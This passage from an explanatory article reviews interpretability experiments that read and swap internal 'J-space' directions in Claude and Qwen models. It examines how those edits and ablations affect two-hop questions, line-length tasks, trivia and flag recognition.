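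This flexibility has limits. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words produced the matching answer. Of these categories, countries had 42 successes in 48 swaps, while number words had none in 48. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that do not match the number words.

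### One passage, several tasks

To compare tasks that need the same information, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish that did not mention what language it was in. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the states at the question and asked the model to do different things:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
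| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was much the same for all eight passages tested. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, even those the swap did not affect.

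The result for continuing the passage is less surprising given that the swap changed neither the Spanish words in the prompt nor the model's states at those words. The model could still pick up the right vocabulary and grammar from the passage without using a state that represents the language.

A task about line length avoids this problem, because no word in the prompt gives the number of characters in a line. The researchers showed the model passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue the passage with the same line breaks, to say how long a line was, or to give the first letter of that number. In one case, the model normally answered the two questions with "46" and "F", for forty-six. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, at every token position. The answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks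 did not move.

Across 11 passages, the reported counts and first letters reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not. Numbers almost never appeared in the lens when the model only had to continue the text. They appeared more often when it had to report the count, and most often when it had to find the first letter. In that last task, the count is clearly an intermediate because the model outputs only a letter.

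Another experiment tested the difference between naming a concept and using it as an intermediate. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. The model had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. To do the second task reliably, it had to identify France and then avoid it. Removing the direction for the implied concept from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer in the second. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a smaller effect. The test used 63 items on which the model normally did both tasks well.

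### A difference in format

A model needs an intermediate representation to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places. To place each break, it needs information about the line's current length. The text does not state this length, so the model has to compute it and use the result in producing its output. An internal state that carries this information to the output is an intermediate representation. Gurnee and colleagues agree that the model has the relevant information and uses it in all these tasks, whether or not it does so through the J-space.

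They also show that either form of information can be present without the other. They trained probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, and removed the J-space component from each probe's direction. Sentences in the past tense raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, although "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine that it was Python, "Python" rose in the lens's ranking, but the Python probe's output barely changed.

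The experiments therefore compare two formats for information, rather than tasks with and without representations. If a J-lens swap changes an answer in the predicted way, that is good evidence the model uses an intermediate in a form it could put into words. If the swap changes nothing, the model may use no intermediate, or it may use one in another form. A state used only to decide where lines break would still be on the continuum that Clark and Toribio proposed, but lower than one used to answer many questions.

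The distinction between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that do not also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that bypass the J-space "automatic" and suggest that automatic tasks could even be defined this way, which would make it trivially true that they do not need the J-space. A more informative claim would let us predict which tasks need it before anyone runs the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate to whatever computation the context calls for, but they say they cannot yet make such predictions for arbitrary tasks.

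### Removing the J-space

The researchers then removed the J-space more broadly. At each token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the state's component along each. They kept any direction whose token the model was most likely to output, to disrupt the model's internal reasoning rather than its ability to produce a word.

Under the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction suffered much less. Where the predicted word did change, it often depended on something that the passage only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but continued with something more generic. The effects on other tasks differed widely:

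| Little or no loss | Fell below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
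| | Writing sonnets |

The table suggests a simpler division than Anthropic's description of the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". In the left column, the prompt contains the answer or leaves only a few possible ones, while the tasks in the right column require the model to come up with the words itself. A damaged model can more easily recognise the right option than produce the right word from a vocabulary of many thousands, so some of the difference between the columns may have nothing to do with intermediates.

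This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also has to produce words when it continues ordinary text, and it could still do that. A fairer comparison would keep the form of the answer the same. Researchers could give two-hop questions a list of options and ask one-step questions without one. If intermediates explain the difference, performance should still fall more on the two-hop questions.

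### Why trivia questions suffer

The drop on TriviaQA fits poorly with the proposed distinction. Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a fact in one step among the tasks that don't need the J-space, and Anthropic says the same of recalling simple facts. Trivia questions seem to be a typical case of such recall, yet the ablated model did worse on them than the intact Haiku 4.5.

Some trivia questions may take two steps. A question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* describes its subject instead of naming it, so the model may first have to identify Tchaikovsky. If questions like this account for the loss, the model should still do well on questions that name their subject. Alternatively, the J-space may matter whenever a model has to produce a fact instead of choosing it from a list, however many steps the question takes.

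The ablation may also remove the answer itself. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attention extracts "Apple" from the state at "Beats Music". At that point, "Apple" may not be among the most likely next words, so the ablation could delete it before attention extracts it. The loss would then show that the model needs the J-space to carry an answer from one token position to another, not that it needs an intermediate.

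The swap between France and China is also evidence against a strict separation. Completing "The capital of France is" takes only one step of recall, but changing the J-space changed the answer. The model can evidently use the J-space for simple recall, even if it does not always need to.

### Writing the steps down

On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

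To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, a model has to keep 21 in an internal state until a later layer can double it. If it first writes "4 + 17 = 21", the number becomes part of its input, and attention can retrieve it at every later position, starting from the early layers. The model also runs through all its layers again for each new token, so it does not have to fit every step into one run. Writing out the bridge entity would likewise help with two-hop questions where it otherwise appears too late for the layers that could use it.

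The design of the ablation may exaggerate the benefit of writing out steps. The ablation spares the model's most likely outputs, which include "21" when the model is about to write it. If the model answers directly, 21 is not a likely output and the ablation can remove it, so the model loses more of the states it needs. This does not undermine the explanation, since the model only has to hold a number internally until it writes it down, but it makes the size of the benefit hard to interpret.

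A question may require an internal state for its bridge entity if the model has to answer at once, but not if it can write out its reasoning first. A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" still has to recall Texas, but Texas is now its output for that step rather than an intermediate. The model also has to work out which step to write next, and may need other intermediates for that.

### Concepts that are not single words

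The J-lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. On a question whose intermediate was photosynthesis, it showed the fragment "phot". Swapping that fragment is not the same as swapping the concept, even if a reader could guess the full word. Some of the 30% of two-hop swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5 may have failed because the model represents the intermediate along a direction that does not correspond to any single token.

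To deal with longer names, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. For each word, they averaged the model's states at the ends of its passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and adjusted for the directions in which the activations vary most. The resulting "template" directions worked about equally well for words of any length, whereas the J-lens got much worse as names got longer. When asked about the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian", but swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed its answer to "German".

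Templates sometimes show the answer too early instead of the intermediate. They are based on which states precede a word, while the J-lens is based on what those states cause. Both methods also treat a state as a list of separate concepts, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them.

### A test with flags

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but they can apply the method to open models. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted it to models that take images as well as text, and tested it mainly on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They found that the question affects which information is readable. In photographs with several objects, the name of the object the question asked about tended to rank above the names of the others in the middle and later layers, even though the question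 did not name it. Similarly, line counts appeared in Claude's J-space when a task called for them.

Huang and Wang also showed the model a Canadian flag and asked either which country it belonged to or what that country's capital was. Canada is the bridge entity in the second question. When they swapped the direction for the token "Canada" with the one for "Australia", the model named Australia as the country but still gave Ottawa as the capital. This result alone would suggest that the model finds the capital without using the country.

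They then described each country by a set of token directions that together best reproduce how its state differs from those of other countries. For Canada, the set included "Canadian" and "maple". They replaced the state's component along 25 such directions per country with the corresponding component from a run on the Australian flag, and the answer for the capital changed to Canberra. Over many pairs of flags, even five directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, while sets of about eight variants of the country's name, such as translations, redirected fewer than half. So if swapping a single word doesn't change an answer, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

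But the larger swap is less specific. Huang and Wang edited every layer of the part of the model that produces text, and took the replacement states from runs in which the model was answering the same question about the Australian flag. The late-layer states in those runs presumably already contained "Canberra". The researchers left out the tokens for capitals when choosing the directions, but a direction for Australia could still overlap with the one for Canberra. Some of the effect may therefore come from inserting the answer rather than the country. Replacement states from a question about Australia's currency would avoid this problem.
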